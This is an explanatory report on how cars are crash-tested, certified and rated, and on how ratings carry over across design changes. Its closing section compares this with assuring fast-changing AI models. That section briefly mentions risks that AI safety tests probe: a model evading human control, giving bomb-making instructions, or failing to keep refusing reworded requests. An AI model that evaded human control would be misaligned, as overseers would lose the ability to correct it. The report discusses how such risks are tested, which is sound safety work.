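# Crash testing of changing car models, and whether AI can be assured the same way

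## What does it mean to test a crash rather than a design?

A crash test is a staged collision that measures how well a vehicle protects the people inside it. In one common version, a cable tows a new car down a track and into a rigid concrete barrier at 35 miles an hour (56 km/h). The collision takes little more than a tenth of a second. Dummies in the front seats have sensors in the head, neck, chest and legs, and engineers use the readings to estimate the chance that a person in the same seat would have been seriously injured. Governments write such tests into law, and consumer programmes use them to rate cars for buyers.

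The tester can do all this without knowing how the manufacturer engineered the car, including the grade of steel in the front rails, the program that fires the airbags and the simulations behind both. If the dummy's head hits the steering wheel too hard, the car has done badly, even if its engineers had good reasons to expect otherwise. A new kind of structure earns a good result if the readings are low. But the tester learns rather little else. The readings cover one car hitting one obstacle at one speed, with one or two sizes of dummy. They don't show why the front end folded as it did or how often cars of this model will crash.

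Manufacturers change their cars almost every year, yet crash tests seem to have remained useful. This seems to conflict with one view of dangerous technology, which holds that a complex machine becomes dependable only if its makers keep its design stable for decades. It also matters to people who want to assure the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because AI developers replace their products faster than any car maker does.

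### Outcome tests and design analysis

The barrier test is an outcome test, which measures what a product does under set conditions without examining its design. In design analysis, engineers instead go through the design part by part, list the ways each part can fail, estimate how likely each failure is and work out its consequences.

Civil aviation relies heavily on design analysis. *It's the robot's fault! Artificial intelligence in the aerospace sector*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes aircraft certification as an analysis of every element of a system under all operating conditions, which authorities back up by studying how the equipment performs in service. According to Cosgrove's *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* (1994), failure analyses must show that the chance of losing the aircraft through any failure or combination of failures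 is one in a billion or less.

Engineers reach such numbers largely by multiplication. Suppose that a hydraulic system fails once in 100,000 hours. If the aircraft carries two of them, and if they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100,000 times one in 100,000, or one in ten billion. Nobody has to watch it happen. The weak point is the word "independently". John Downer, a scholar of science and technology at the University of Bristol, examined this reasoning in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) and argued that regulators' reliance on redundancy leads to imperfect predictions about how redundant systems behave in practice. His paper begins on 24 June 1982. That night a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines, which no calculation from separate engine failures would have led anyone to expect. (The crew restarted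 enough of them to land.)

### Why testing cannot vouch for an airliner

Downer makes the wider argument in *Rational Accidents* (2024), a book about technologies that society cannot afford to let fail, chiefly jetliners and nuclear reactors. It starts from how rarely jetliners fail. The accident record implies that their critical systems now run for more than a billion hours, on average, between failures, as Downer points out in a shorter essay, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

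One system on a test bench would take over 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, and a thousand systems running day and night would take 114 years. Even a billion hours is too short a test. If a system fails at a constant rate, on average once in M hours, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−T/M). A system that just meets the target of one failure in a billion hours therefore has a 37% chance of surviving a billion-hour test, and one that fails twice as often has a 14% chance. For the usual 95% confidence that a system meets the target, the tester needs about three billion hours without a failure.

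Even if somebody found the time, the results would still describe the test, and tests never match real use exactly. In aviation, for example, engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine to see whether it holds together, but they have to choose which birds, how many, and how fast. Downer calls this "the problem of relevance" in the chapter on testing in *Rational Accidents*. For ordinary purposes the mismatch is tolerable. To build something that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers must foresee what might go wrong once in 10,000 hours. Downer observes that each further "nine" of reliability (99.99%, 99.999% and so on) requires them to capture circumstances ten times more obscure. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, an odd interaction between a material and the weather, or a rare combination of inputs to a computer, is enough to spoil the prediction, and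 probably nobody thought to test for it.

Downer grants that tests, models and oversight are enough to manage the performance of most systems. He claims only that they stop being useful well short of the performance airliners need.

### How airliners became predictable anyway

Airliners do reach the level that testing cannot demonstrate. Downer attributes this to three interdependent factors: designs change little, service experience accumulates, and engineers refine the design after accidents.

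Downer calls the first of these design stability, meaning the industry's reluctance to change a proven design. Most large jets still follow the layout of the late 1950s, a metal tube with swept wings and engines hung beneath them. He describes manufacturers that delayed or gave up new materials and architectures which, on paper, promised a large commercial advantage. They did so because hours flown by an old aircraft are evidence about a new one only so far as the two are alike.

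Airliners fly about 45 million hours a year, according to Hongbin Li's summary of the book, *The Recursive Cycle for Ultra Reliability*. At that rate the world's fleet flies a billion hours in about 22 years, in real weather and with real maintenance, so the problem of relevance disappears. For nuclear power, Li gives a total of about 17,000 reactor-years as of 2019. That is roughly 150 million hours, little more than three years of airline flying, and reactor designs have changed a good deal from one generation to the next. This difference is why Downer is sceptical about reactors. Reactor engineers may be just as careful, but they have far less operating experience to check their analyses against.

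Some flaws come to light only through accidents. In 1988 part of the cabin roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, an old Boeing 737, in mid-air. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, used the case to dispute the assumption that a failure always points to somebody's error. He argued that some accidents, which he later called "rational accidents", come from beliefs that were reasonable at the time but that no amount of diligence would have shown to be false beforehand. An industry can investigate each accident and correct every aircraft that shares the flaw, but this is worth the effort only when many aircraft share the design.

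Experience with earlier designs helps much less after a large change. The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, had novel square windows that promoted the cracks behind a series of breakups, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*. Composites, the fibre-and-resin materials that have replaced much of the aluminium in newer aircraft, raise a similar worry. *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation*, an engineering text, attributes the safety of metal aircraft to trial and error and says that very little of that knowledge carries over to composites.

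Concorde is a useful contrast case for Downer because it was tested extensively. In a history of the aircraft, Grant Maloy Smith quotes the author Stephen Skinner as saying that the test programme lasted almost seven years and included more than 5,000 flying hours, twice as many as for the much later Airbus A380. Yet 5,000 hours is a tiny sample for detecting rare faults. By the formula above, an aircraft with a catastrophic fault that strikes once in 100,000 hours, ten thousand times the acceptable rate, would have a 95% chance of completing such a programme without the fault occurring. Engineers could also learn little about Concorde from the hours flown by ordinary jets, because nothing else in airline service had its slender delta-winged design or cruised at twice the speed of sound. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, so experience with them accumulated slowly. In July 2000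 one of them ran over a strip of metal on take-off from Paris. A tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, and the crash killed 113 people.

Concorde had made fewer than 100,000 flights when it had its one fatal crash. That is a rate of more than ten per million flights, many times worse than that of conventional jets. The day before, the rate was zero. Because a single crash decides the figure, Concorde is weak evidence that novelty makes aircraft dangerous. It is much better evidence that no one can tell from a small fleet how safe an unusual design is, however thoroughly its makers test it.

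Design stability is hard to rely on because somebody has to judge when a design has changed. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but Downer notes that they can never perfectly define a light modification. Boeing's 737 MAX descends from a 1960s aircraft, and two of them crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. He adds that, besides stable designs, the industry's record depended on costly research into close calls and a willingness to accept findings of fault, neither of which a regulator can fully enforce from outside.

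### Why cars look like a counterexample

Car makers show little of this restraint. They redesign a model every few years and alter it in between, and they have introduced new steels, new airbags and, lately, half-tonne batteries under the floor without waiting for decades of service to prove them. A redesigned car arrives with no road experience. Testers crash a few examples into barriers, and buyers and regulators treat the results as informative from the first day of sale. Test programmes must decide when a changed car needs a new test, much as aviation regulators must recognise a light modification, but they don't require a stable design before publishing a rating. If Downer is right that assurance needs stability, crash testing ought not to work.

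The conflict mostly disappears once we split a vehicle's harm per mile into two factors, the number of crashes per mile and the average harm per crash. Downer's claim is about the first factor, how rarely a system fails. A crash test addresses the second by measuring what engineers call crashworthiness, or how well a vehicle protects people in a crash.

People can survive a crash caused by a serious reliability failure. In January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 came down short of the runway at Heathrow because ice in the fuel system had starved both engines of fuel almost at once. This was the kind of failure that Downer describes, in which an obscure interaction defeats redundancy, yet the aircraft proved crashworthy and all 152 people aboard survived. Airliners get less credit for surviving crashes than for avoiding them, and one of Downer's chapters deals partly with "neglected survivability".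 But seats and belts do little for people in a jet that breaks up at cruising height, so their safety depends almost entirely on preventing the accident. Cars crash often, mostly because of what drivers do, and at speeds where a good structure can determine who survives.

Someone who wants to know how rarely a system fails has to wait for failures, and almost every hour passes without one. A crash tester causes the failure, so every trial produces graded measurements of how close the dummy came to injury. A car maker can therefore change the design and test it again without waiting a billion hours for an answer.

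Downer's argument still partly applies to cars. Crash tests avoid the difficulty about time but not the one about relevance. They use dummies in place of people and concrete blocks in place of oncoming lorries, and their value depends on whether a few staged crashes can represent the many different ones on the road. The difficulty about time returns when protection depends on a device that has to work when needed, because a crash test is good evidence about how a structure folds but poor evidence about a rare fault in a component. An airbag that failed to fire in one crash out of a thousand would still pass ten tests in a row about 99 times in 100.

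### The same question for AI

A general-purpose AI model can be used for many tasks its developer did not specify. The best-known examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the same company may sell for drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions. Developers train such a model on vast quantities of text and other data instead of writing out the rules it follows. Its design is hard to analyse because its behaviour emerges from billions of numerical settings that nobody can yet read as an engineer reads a drawing. Developers also replace their models within months, and a new model may behave differently in ways they did not intend, so experience with any one version goes out of date before much of it has accumulated. General-purpose AI will therefore be hard to assure if safety assurance needs a stable design. But if outcome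 tests can work without one, as they seem to for cars, developers might change their models as often as they like and test each in turn.

This report is applying Downer's argument to AI. *Rational Accidents* takes its main cases from aircraft and reactors, although a notice for the talk *When Abstraction Fails* lists autonomous systems and AI among his wider subjects. Other writers have directly compared AI with established industries. Macrae, in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, looks for lessons in governing AI safety from air crash investigators, whose work is how aviation learns from accidents. Proposals for AI "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way, are closer to design analysis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that two prominent proposals, by Buhl and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues, justify the method by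 its use in safety-critical industries.

That borrowing is difficult because traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, as *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models, however, typically looks at risks beyond any particular application, such as whether a model could evade human control or produce instructions for making bombs.

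Most of that work relies on AI safety tests, which measure a model's dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour, usually from its outputs alone. These are outcome tests, but it is less clear which of the two factors they measure. A tester who asks a model how to make a bomb supplies the dangerous situation, just as a crash laboratory supplies the crash. But whether the model will keep refusing through millions of such requests, in wordings that no tester tried, is a matter of how rarely it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) in those terms, and argues that a model can have a good average score on a benchmark and still be unreliable in real use. To that extent, AI safety testers need to show that failures are rare, as airliner makers do, but they use the car crash test's method of creating the dangerous situation.

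## How is a car crash-tested, and who says it has passed?

In the United States, the 35 mph barrier crash is part of the law on new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, sets it out in Standard No. 208, which covers occupant protection. NHTSA publishes nearly every detail of the test, down to the filter that laboratories apply to the sensor signals, so it is easy to follow from beginning to end.

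### Buying the car

According to NHTSA's account of its compliance office, the office selects models at random each year and buys them from new-car dealers after taking competitive bids, rather than asking manufacturers for cars. NHTSA says it buys them this way so that they represent what a consumer could buy. Independent laboratories under contract then test the cars.

If a maker supplied its own test car, it could pick one with unusually good welds or build one by hand from thicker steel. The laboratory might never notice, because it doesn't examine the design. Buying the car from a dealer prevents this cheaply. It also helps NHTSA catch changes the maker has made since its own tests, such as seat belts from a new supplier. But NHTSA can learn little from a single car about how much cars from the same production line vary.

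### Setting up the crash

Under NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016), a recent car must protect belted dummies when the full width of its front runs straight into a fixed, rigid barrier at any speed up to 56 km/h (35 mph). Because the barrier neither moves nor crumples, a crash at 56 km/h is about as severe as a head-on collision between two identical cars, each travelling at that speed. The standard also includes a crash with unbelted dummies, at between 32 and 40 km/h, to protect people who don't wear belts.

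The words "any speed up to" make the legal duty wider than the test. A car that protects its occupants at 56 km/h but not at 45 km/h does not comply with the law, yet a laboratory with one car has to choose one speed. In its account of its compliance office, NHTSA warns makers that its laboratory procedures may be less strict than the standard, so a maker that runs only those tests has no guarantee that its car complies.

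Each front seat holds a Hybrid III, a dummy the size of a mid-sized (50th-percentile) man. In May 2000 NHTSA added more dummies, tests and injury limits to the standard, partly to reduce the harm airbags could do to small women and young children. NHTSA had also written its standards for vehicles with somebody sitting behind a steering wheel, so in 2022 it issued *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, a rule for vehicles without manual controls.

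Technicians seat the dummies carefully, because a small change of posture can change the readings. *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026), from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars for buyers, allows the hip joint to be no more than 13 mm from its target, forwards or back, up or down. The laboratory lightly tapes the driver dummy's thumbs to the steering wheel, with the hands at a quarter to three. The carmaker's representatives may watch and ask for corrections, but they may not adjust anything themselves. The laboratory sends away any representative who interferes again after a warning.

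Some cars have seat sensors that recognise people but not dummies, so their airbags would stay off in a crash test. Standard 208 therefore requires the maker to give NHTSA any information and equipment it needs to bypass the sensor. This is a small exception to the principle that testers can ignore a car's design.

The laboratory uses data from the first 300 milliseconds after the car hits the barrier. Instruments in the dummy measure the acceleration of the head and chest, how far the breastbone moves towards the spine, and the forces in the neck and thighs.

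### Turning a blow to the head into a number

Engineers reduce these recordings to injury criteria, numbers that stand for the risk of particular injuries. The best known is the head injury criterion, or HIC. In the version that applies to recent cars, it is

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

where the integral runs from time t₁ to time t₂, and t₂ − t₁ is at most 15 milliseconds.

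Here a(t) is the acceleration of the dummy's head at its centre of gravity, combining all three directions and expressed in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity. The formula averages a(t) over a window from t₁ to t₂ by integrating it and dividing by the window's length. It then raises this average to the power 2.5 and multiplies the result by the window's length in seconds. A computer tries every window of up to 15 milliseconds and keeps the highest score.

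If the head undergoes a constant 60 g for 15 milliseconds, the HIC is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418. At a constant 75 g for the same time, it is about 731. The limit for the mid-sized male Hybrid III is 700, so the dummy passes at 60 g and fails at 75 g. Because of the exponent, raising the acceleration by a quarter raises the score by three-quarters. Researchers chose 2.5 to fit experiments, many of them on cadavers and animals, in which the head could withstand a violent acceleration only if it was brief. A spike of 100 g that lasts 3 milliseconds therefore scores only 300.

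The length of the window also affects the result. For older cars, Standard 208 uses windows of up to 36 milliseconds and a limit of 1,000. A steady 60 g to the head for 36 milliseconds scores about 1,004 under the older rule and narrowly fails, but scores 418 under the newer rule and passes comfortably. The HIC also leaves out the rotation of the head, which can injure the brain. It is a useful convention for comparing blows, but it doesn't measure injury directly, and only accident records can show whether cars with low scores protect people better on the road.

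The car must also meet limits for the rest of the body:

| Part of the dummy | What the laboratory measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Head | HIC, in windows of up to 15 ms | 700 |
| Neck | Force and bending combined (Nij) | 1.0 |
| Neck | Stretching force | 4,170 newtons |
| Neck | Compressing force | 4,000 newtons |
| Chest | Acceleration, except for peaks totalling 3 ms or less | 60 g |
| Chest | Movement of the breastbone towards the spine | 63 mm |
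| Each thigh | Force along the bone | 2,250 pounds (about 10,000 newtons) |

Nij, a measure of neck injury risk, combines the force along the neck with the bending. Engineers divide each by its critical value and add the two fractions. Half the critical tension and half the critical backward bending together reach the limit of 1.0, although each alone would give only 0.5. The critical value for backward bending is less than half the one for forward bending.

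The dummy must also stay inside the passenger compartment. A car must meet all of these requirements, so excellent head protection can't make up for a crushed chest.

### American law: the maker certifies its own car

The standards rest on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the Act requires each standard to be practicable, to meet a need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". A maker and a regulator could argue indefinitely about whether a car has a strong front end, but either can run a test to check whether it meets a HIC limit of 700. In 1972, after Chrysler and other makers sued, a federal appeals court applied this requirement and sent part of Standard 208 back to the regulator. The court found that the regulator had not specified the dummy closely enough for different laboratories to get the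 same result.

Rules of this kind are performance standards. They set the result a car must achieve and leave the design to the maker, so an unfamiliar design needs no special permission. NHTSA's *Quick Reference Guide (2010 Version) to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2011) describes these standards as minimum safety performance requirements.

The maker certifies that each car complies with federal safety standards, and the law requires it to exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, but it checks this self-certification by buying cars from dealers and testing them.

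If a purchased car appears to fail, the maker can examine it, question the laboratory's staff and review the calibration records. NHTSA's engineers then decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a formal investigation. They may tell the maker that a recall is needed, which means it must notify owners and provide a remedy. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can hold a public hearing and make a final decision of noncompliance. The handbook lists civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation, and each vehicle counts separately under the statute, so the total for a popular model can be large. All this happens after people have started driving the car, so the system depends on makers meeting the standard beforehand because they expect violations to be caught.

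### Type approval: an authority decides before the sale

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Many of the technical requirements come from United Nations regulations. UN Regulation No. 137 covers a full-width frontal crash at 50 km/h, and Regulation No. 94 covers a frontal crash at 56 km/h in which 40% of the car's width hits a deformable barrier. The maker presents a vehicle that represents the type, and an authority such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt relies on a designated technical service to conduct or witness the tests. Other countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval.

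Unlike NHTSA, the authority can keep a car off the market by refusing approval. It can also check later whether the factory is still building the car as approved, and withdraw the approval if not. The system's weak point is that the maker supplies the test car, which may perform better than the cars built later. Since 2020, European Union law has also required national authorities to check vehicles already on the market, which brings the system somewhat closer to the American practice of buying test cars from dealers.

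Both systems use similar crash tests. They differ in when an official looks at the evidence and in who has to act if the car turns out to be bad.

### Ratings: grades for cars that are already legal

A maker gets no legal credit for doing better than the limit. Cars with a HIC of 690 and 300 both pass, though most buyers would prefer the second. Programmes that publish ratings give makers a reason to go further. NHTSA has run one alongside its legal work since 1979, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. The programme converts the estimated chances of serious injury into a score of up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In one of its tests, added in 2012, only a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h.

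Euro NCAP's main frontal crash test, introduced in 2020, uses a moving barrier. The car and a trolley with a crushable face travel toward each other at 50 km/h each and collide with half the car's width overlapping, according to Sandner's conference paper on the test. Euro NCAP has since raised the trolley's weight from 1,400 kg to 1,500 kg because European cars have become heavier.

A heavy car benefits from its weight when it hits a trolley, but not when it hits a fixed wall. Ignoring spinning and rebound, if a 2,000 kg car and the 1,500 kg trolley meet head-on at 50 km/h each and move off together, they continue at about 7 km/h in the car's direction. The car has lost 43 km/h, while the trolley's speed has changed by 57 km/h. In a real crash, the lighter car and the people in it would take the larger change. Euro NCAP therefore also assesses how a car's front end contributes to injuries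 in the collision, as Just Auto reported when the trolley test replaced a fixed-barrier test that Euro NCAP had used for 23 years.

WardsAuto watched one of these crashes, involving an electric Zeekr X, at a laboratory in Helmond, in the Netherlands. In less than half a second, the collision produced 300 channels of data from the car and the dummies. One of the dummies had a list price of more than €1.3 million. The car was badly damaged, but rescuers could still open all the doors.

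Under the 2026 protocol, THOR, a newer mid-sized male dummy, sits in the driver's seat for this test. Auto Express' *What is Euro NCAP* puts its price at £600,000 and explains that Euro NCAP adopted it to better represent how human bodies behave in collisions. A Hybrid III dummy the size of a small woman sits beside it, and dummies of a six-year-old and a ten-year-old sit behind. Each of the four can earn the car up to five points. For the adults, Euro NCAP divides these equally among the head and neck, the chest and abdomen, the knees to pelvis, and the lower legs. A car with a mediocre chest reading therefore loses some points, whereas exceeding one legal limit would fail it outright.

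The moving-barrier test supplies 20 of the 40 points for frontal protection. A full-width crash supplies another 10, and the last 10 come from extra tests for which the maker provides the data. Frontal protection is only part of the overall rating. *Euro NCAP* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, lists four factors: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Each carries up to 100 points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. A buyer who wants to know how well a car protects people in a crash therefore needs the crash-protection score as well as the stars.

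Euro NCAP and IIHS can't order a recall or stop a sale, and a low star rating from NHTSA doesn't make a car illegal. The ratings put pressure on a maker through publicity, so it can ignore a bad one if its customers do. It must meet legal limits whether or not customers care about them.

### What the maker has to know about the design

Carmakers need to find out whether a car is dangerous before its official crash test, because by then the factory's tools exist, and changing the front structure may mean replacing some of them. Engineers start with simulation. They divide a computer model of the car into very small elements and calculate, in tiny steps of time, how each one bends or tears. This lets them try a different beam thickness or airbag timing without building anything. Makers also crash prototypes in their own laboratories, partly to check the computer model.

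In a May 1996 letter to a company that planned to build a small number of vehicles, NHTSA explained that American law doesn't require a carmaker to conduct any tests. Testing to the published procedure is the soundest course, but a maker may instead certify its cars from computer simulations, engineering studies or calculations, so in principle a car can go on sale before any have been crash-tested. The maker should keep its data in case NHTSA asks for them.

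The makers' own tests also have to be stricter than the law requires. A design that scores 690 in a simulation could easily score 710 in a laboratory, where the dummy sits a little differently and the steel comes from another batch. NHTSA's compliance office therefore advises makers to leave a margin by testing more severely than it does.

Design analysis has also counted towards Euro NCAP's scores since January 2026. CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing* quotes Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, as saying that for 30 years the programme focused mainly on "single point" tests, with one speed and one overlap. Engineers could tune a car to that one point. The new tests cover speeds of 35, 50 and 56 km/h and dummies the size of a small woman, a mid-sized man and a large man. Crashing a complete car for every combination would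 be slow and expensive, so the maker simulates some of them and tests others on a sled, a platform that carries the car's interior and reproduces the sudden change of speed without destroying a whole vehicle.

The maker supplies all these results, which together are worth 10 of the 40 frontal points. Euro NCAP accepts the simulations only if they meet its validation criteria, and otherwise scores the sled tests alone. Euro NCAP learns about many more kinds of crash this way, but a quarter of the frontal score now depends on evidence that the maker produced about its own car.

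Regulators also dictate some of the design. Standard 208 requires a belt buckle to open with a push-button, and it sets the colours of the airbag warning on the sun visor. A car with airbags must also monitor whether they are ready to fire and show this on an indicator the driver can see. This monitoring may reveal rare faults that a handful of crash tests would miss.

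## What happens when the car's design changes?

A crash test destroys the car, so the result helps buyers only if the cars in the showroom are enough like the one tested. Somebody has to decide whether they are, which is easy while the factory keeps building the same car but harder when the maker fits a bigger battery, moves an airbag or replaces the whole model.

### How 37 tests cover most of the market

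For model year 2025, NHTSA selected 37 vehicles for its five-star crash and rollover tests. It expected these vehicles, together with previously tested models that had not changed significantly, to provide ratings for about 87% of the new vehicle fleet. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Information for the General Public*, a filing about its yearly survey of carmakers, 21 makers produce about 400 models a year for the American market, so the 37 are about 9% of the models. Their share of sales is larger because they include big sellers such as the Toyota Corolla and the Ram 1500, but most of the 87% almost certainly comes from ratings carried over from earlier years.

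The trade press has sometimes missed this. Automotive Fleet's *86% of New Vehicles to Submit to 5-Star Safety Ratings Program* (2021) reported that about 86% of the 2022 fleet would undergo testing, although NHTSA had picked only 32 new vehicles. The share has barely moved in years for which NHTSA chose very different numbers of cars:

| Model year | Vehicles selected for crash tests | Share of new vehicles covered |
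|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 54 | about 85% |
| 2021 | 46 | about 89% |
| 2022 | 32 | about 86% |
| 2025 | 37 | about 87% |
| 2026 | 38 | not stated |

The 2013 figures come from Automotive Fleet, which noted that many of that year's models were carry-overs. The 2021 count includes one model from the year before, a Tesla. For 2026, NHTSA lists the models but doesn't give a share. The 2027 figures, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle*, are for a different test, in which 102 models from 10 makers met new criteria for protecting pedestrians.

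NHTSA doesn't say how many models make up the 87%. If there were 200, each rating would have to last a little over five years, on average, for 37 new tests a year to keep the coverage steady. This is only a rough guide to how often designs change, because not every test follows a redesign. The Chevrolet Equinox, for example, is on both the 2025 and 2026 lists, and the Mazda CX-70 is on the 2025 list twice, as a hybrid and as a plug-in hybrid. Still, the estimate suggests that most cars on sale in any year are, for crash-test purposes, the same as the year before.

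### Who decides that a change doesn't matter

NHTSA relies on the makers to tell it what they have changed. In its *Request Letter* for model year 2021, NHTSA asked them to name, for each model, the last tested version whose rating still applied. If a rating no longer applied, the maker had to describe how the new car differed and give specific reasons. The spreadsheet has four pairs of columns for these answers, evidently one each for the frontal, side-barrier, side-pole and rollover assessments. A car with a new door structure could therefore lose its side rating and keep its frontal one.

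The other questions are mostly about engineering. NHTSA asks whether the car has a separate frame, what wheelbases and weights it comes in, and where each side airbag sits. It also asks which belts have pretensioners (which tighten the belt as the crash begins) and which have load limiters (which then loosen it slightly to reduce the force on the chest). NHTSA then makes what it calls an "engineering judgment" about which body styles and equipment levels a rating will cover. It treats hybrids and electric cars as separate models.

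A crash laboratory can test a car without considering how it works, but NHTSA has to consider this when deciding whether the laboratory needs to crash another one. The outcome test therefore depends on a small design analysis, which the carmaker does beforehand and an official checks.

This process takes very little work. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), complained that the spreadsheet has 588 columns for every model, or 17,640 entries for a company with 30 models. But NHTSA had estimated that a maker needs only five hours per model to fill it in, half of which is data entry. NHTSA budgeted 624 hours a year for its own staff and contractors to prepare the request, collect the answers and approve the letters about ratings. Spread over 400 models, that is about an hour and a half each. Engineers may well spend more time on doubtful cases, but nobody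 could certify an aircraft modification with so little work.

NHTSA can be brief because a mistake has limited consequences. If it wrongly carries over a rating, buyers see one star too many, but the maker must still certify that the changed car meets the legal standards. The more serious weakness is that makers answer voluntarily and know far more about their cars than NHTSA does. A maker has more reason to report an improvement than a cheaper bracket that it expects to make the result slightly worse.

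NHTSA is stricter when someone other than the manufacturer changes the car. Some businesses adapt new cars for drivers with disabilities, which can mean cutting into the floor or replacing the controls. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Safety Labeling* (2006) requires a business that alters a new car enough to need its own certification label to also add a notice that the star ratings may no longer apply. NHTSA does not try to judge how much each alteration matters.

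### Euro NCAP puts numbers on it

Euro NCAP leaves less to judgment. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) lists the ways in which a version of a model may differ from the car that Euro NCAP crashed, and the evidence it requires for each:

| Difference from the tested car | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Same body as far back as the roof pillar behind the rear doors | None |
| Weight within 10% | None |
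| Weight between 10% and 20% different | The maker's own frontal, side and pole results |
| Weight more than 20% different | Official frontal, side and pole tests |
| Wheelbase more than 10% different | The maker's own frontal results |
| Ride height more than 50 mm different | The maker's own frontal, side and pedestrian results |
| Battery-electric, where the tested car was not | Official frontal, side and pole tests |

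Suppose Euro NCAP tested a version weighing 1,800 kg. A version of up to 1,980 kg needs no new evidence because of its weight. Between 1,980 and 2,160 kg, the maker must supply results, which may come from simulations, and above 2,160 kg Euro NCAP wants official crash tests. The new version shares the rating if its test scores are within 10% of the tested car's and its overall star rating would be the same or better.

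These thresholds can't be exactly right, because a car's structure doesn't suddenly change between 1,980 and 1,981 kg, and weakening one weld could do more damage than adding 100 kg. But they are easy to check, and cars with the largest changes go back to the laboratory. Euro NCAP also compares each version with the car it tested, not with the previous version. Otherwise, four successive increases of 9% would each pass the weight rule and together leave the car 41% heavier. Aviation regulators have struggled with this kind of gradual change, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, which evolved from a 1960s design.

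A facelift is a mid-life update that typically brings new lights, bumpers and screens. A maker planning one should contact Euro NCAP about four months before the updated car goes on sale. The maker sends a review of the changes and, where appropriate, its own test data. If it sends nothing, Euro NCAP may assume that the updated car doesn't deserve the old rating. Every rated car also has an annual review, in which the maker confirms that the car's hardware and software are unchanged or that any changes stay within the 10% limits. If the maker doesn't confirm this, Euro NCAP suspends the car's rating.

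The same car often sells under several badges. Euro NCAP gives a "corporate twin" the original car's rating only if the two are identical apart from the name and minor styling, such as the grille's shape. A "partner" model has a similar structure but differs in other ways, so it reuses most of the original's crash results and takes some tests of its own. NHTSA instead defines twins by performance, counting two models as twins for a given test if they would do equally well in it. Without crashing both cars, though, the maker can only know this by comparing their designs.

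A car eventually loses its Euro NCAP rating even if its design never changes, because the tests do change. The rating lasts until the end of the three-year period in which the programme tested the car, plus two more periods. New rules start in 2026, 2029 and 2032, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, so a rating from 2026 expires at the end of 2034 if Euro NCAP keeps to that schedule. An unchanged design therefore earns less trust at Euro NCAP as it ages, whereas in aviation it earns more with every year of service.

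Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) lets a maker ask for a new rating sooner, under the same rules, if it expects a safety improvement to raise at least one of the four main scores by 10%. If the score rises by less, the old rating stands. A maker may also modify a car and repeat a test that went unexpectedly badly, but it must first identify the root cause and convince Euro NCAP that the remedy is robust. It must also correct the cars it has already sold.

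### Extending a legal approval

Type approval works in a similar way. Under European Union law, a maker must tell the approval authority about any change to the details recorded in the approval documents. The authority then decides whether to revise the documents, extend the approval or require a new approval. It extends the approval if, for example, the change requires further tests but the vehicle still belongs to the approved type.

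UN Regulation No. 94, on offset frontal crashes, requires the authority to have the crash test repeated if it judges that a change to the general form of the structure, or an increase in mass of more than 8%, would markedly influence the result. A simpler test is enough for some changes to the interior. The 8% threshold leaves less room for dispute, but an engineer still has to predict the result of a crash test to decide whether one is needed.

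### One car from 2020 to 2026

For example, NHTSA crash-tested the 2020 Tesla Model Y, an electric SUV, alongside 45 vehicles from model year 2021. The car then kept its crash ratings for several years. NHTSA chose it again for 2024, this time to check its driver-assistance systems, according to Autobody News' *NHTSA to Test Majority of 2024 Vehicles in 5-Star Safety Ratings Tests*.

Tesla gave the 2026 Model Y a new front, rear and interior but kept the wheelbase and general layout. Many reviewers called this a facelift. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) calls it a redesign, and IIHS gave the car new ratings, with good results throughout. NHTSA also put the Model Y back on its crash-test list. Later, NHTSA announced that the "later release" 2026 Model Y was the first vehicle to pass its new driver-assistance tests, so even a single model year can include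 more than one version that testers need to distinguish.

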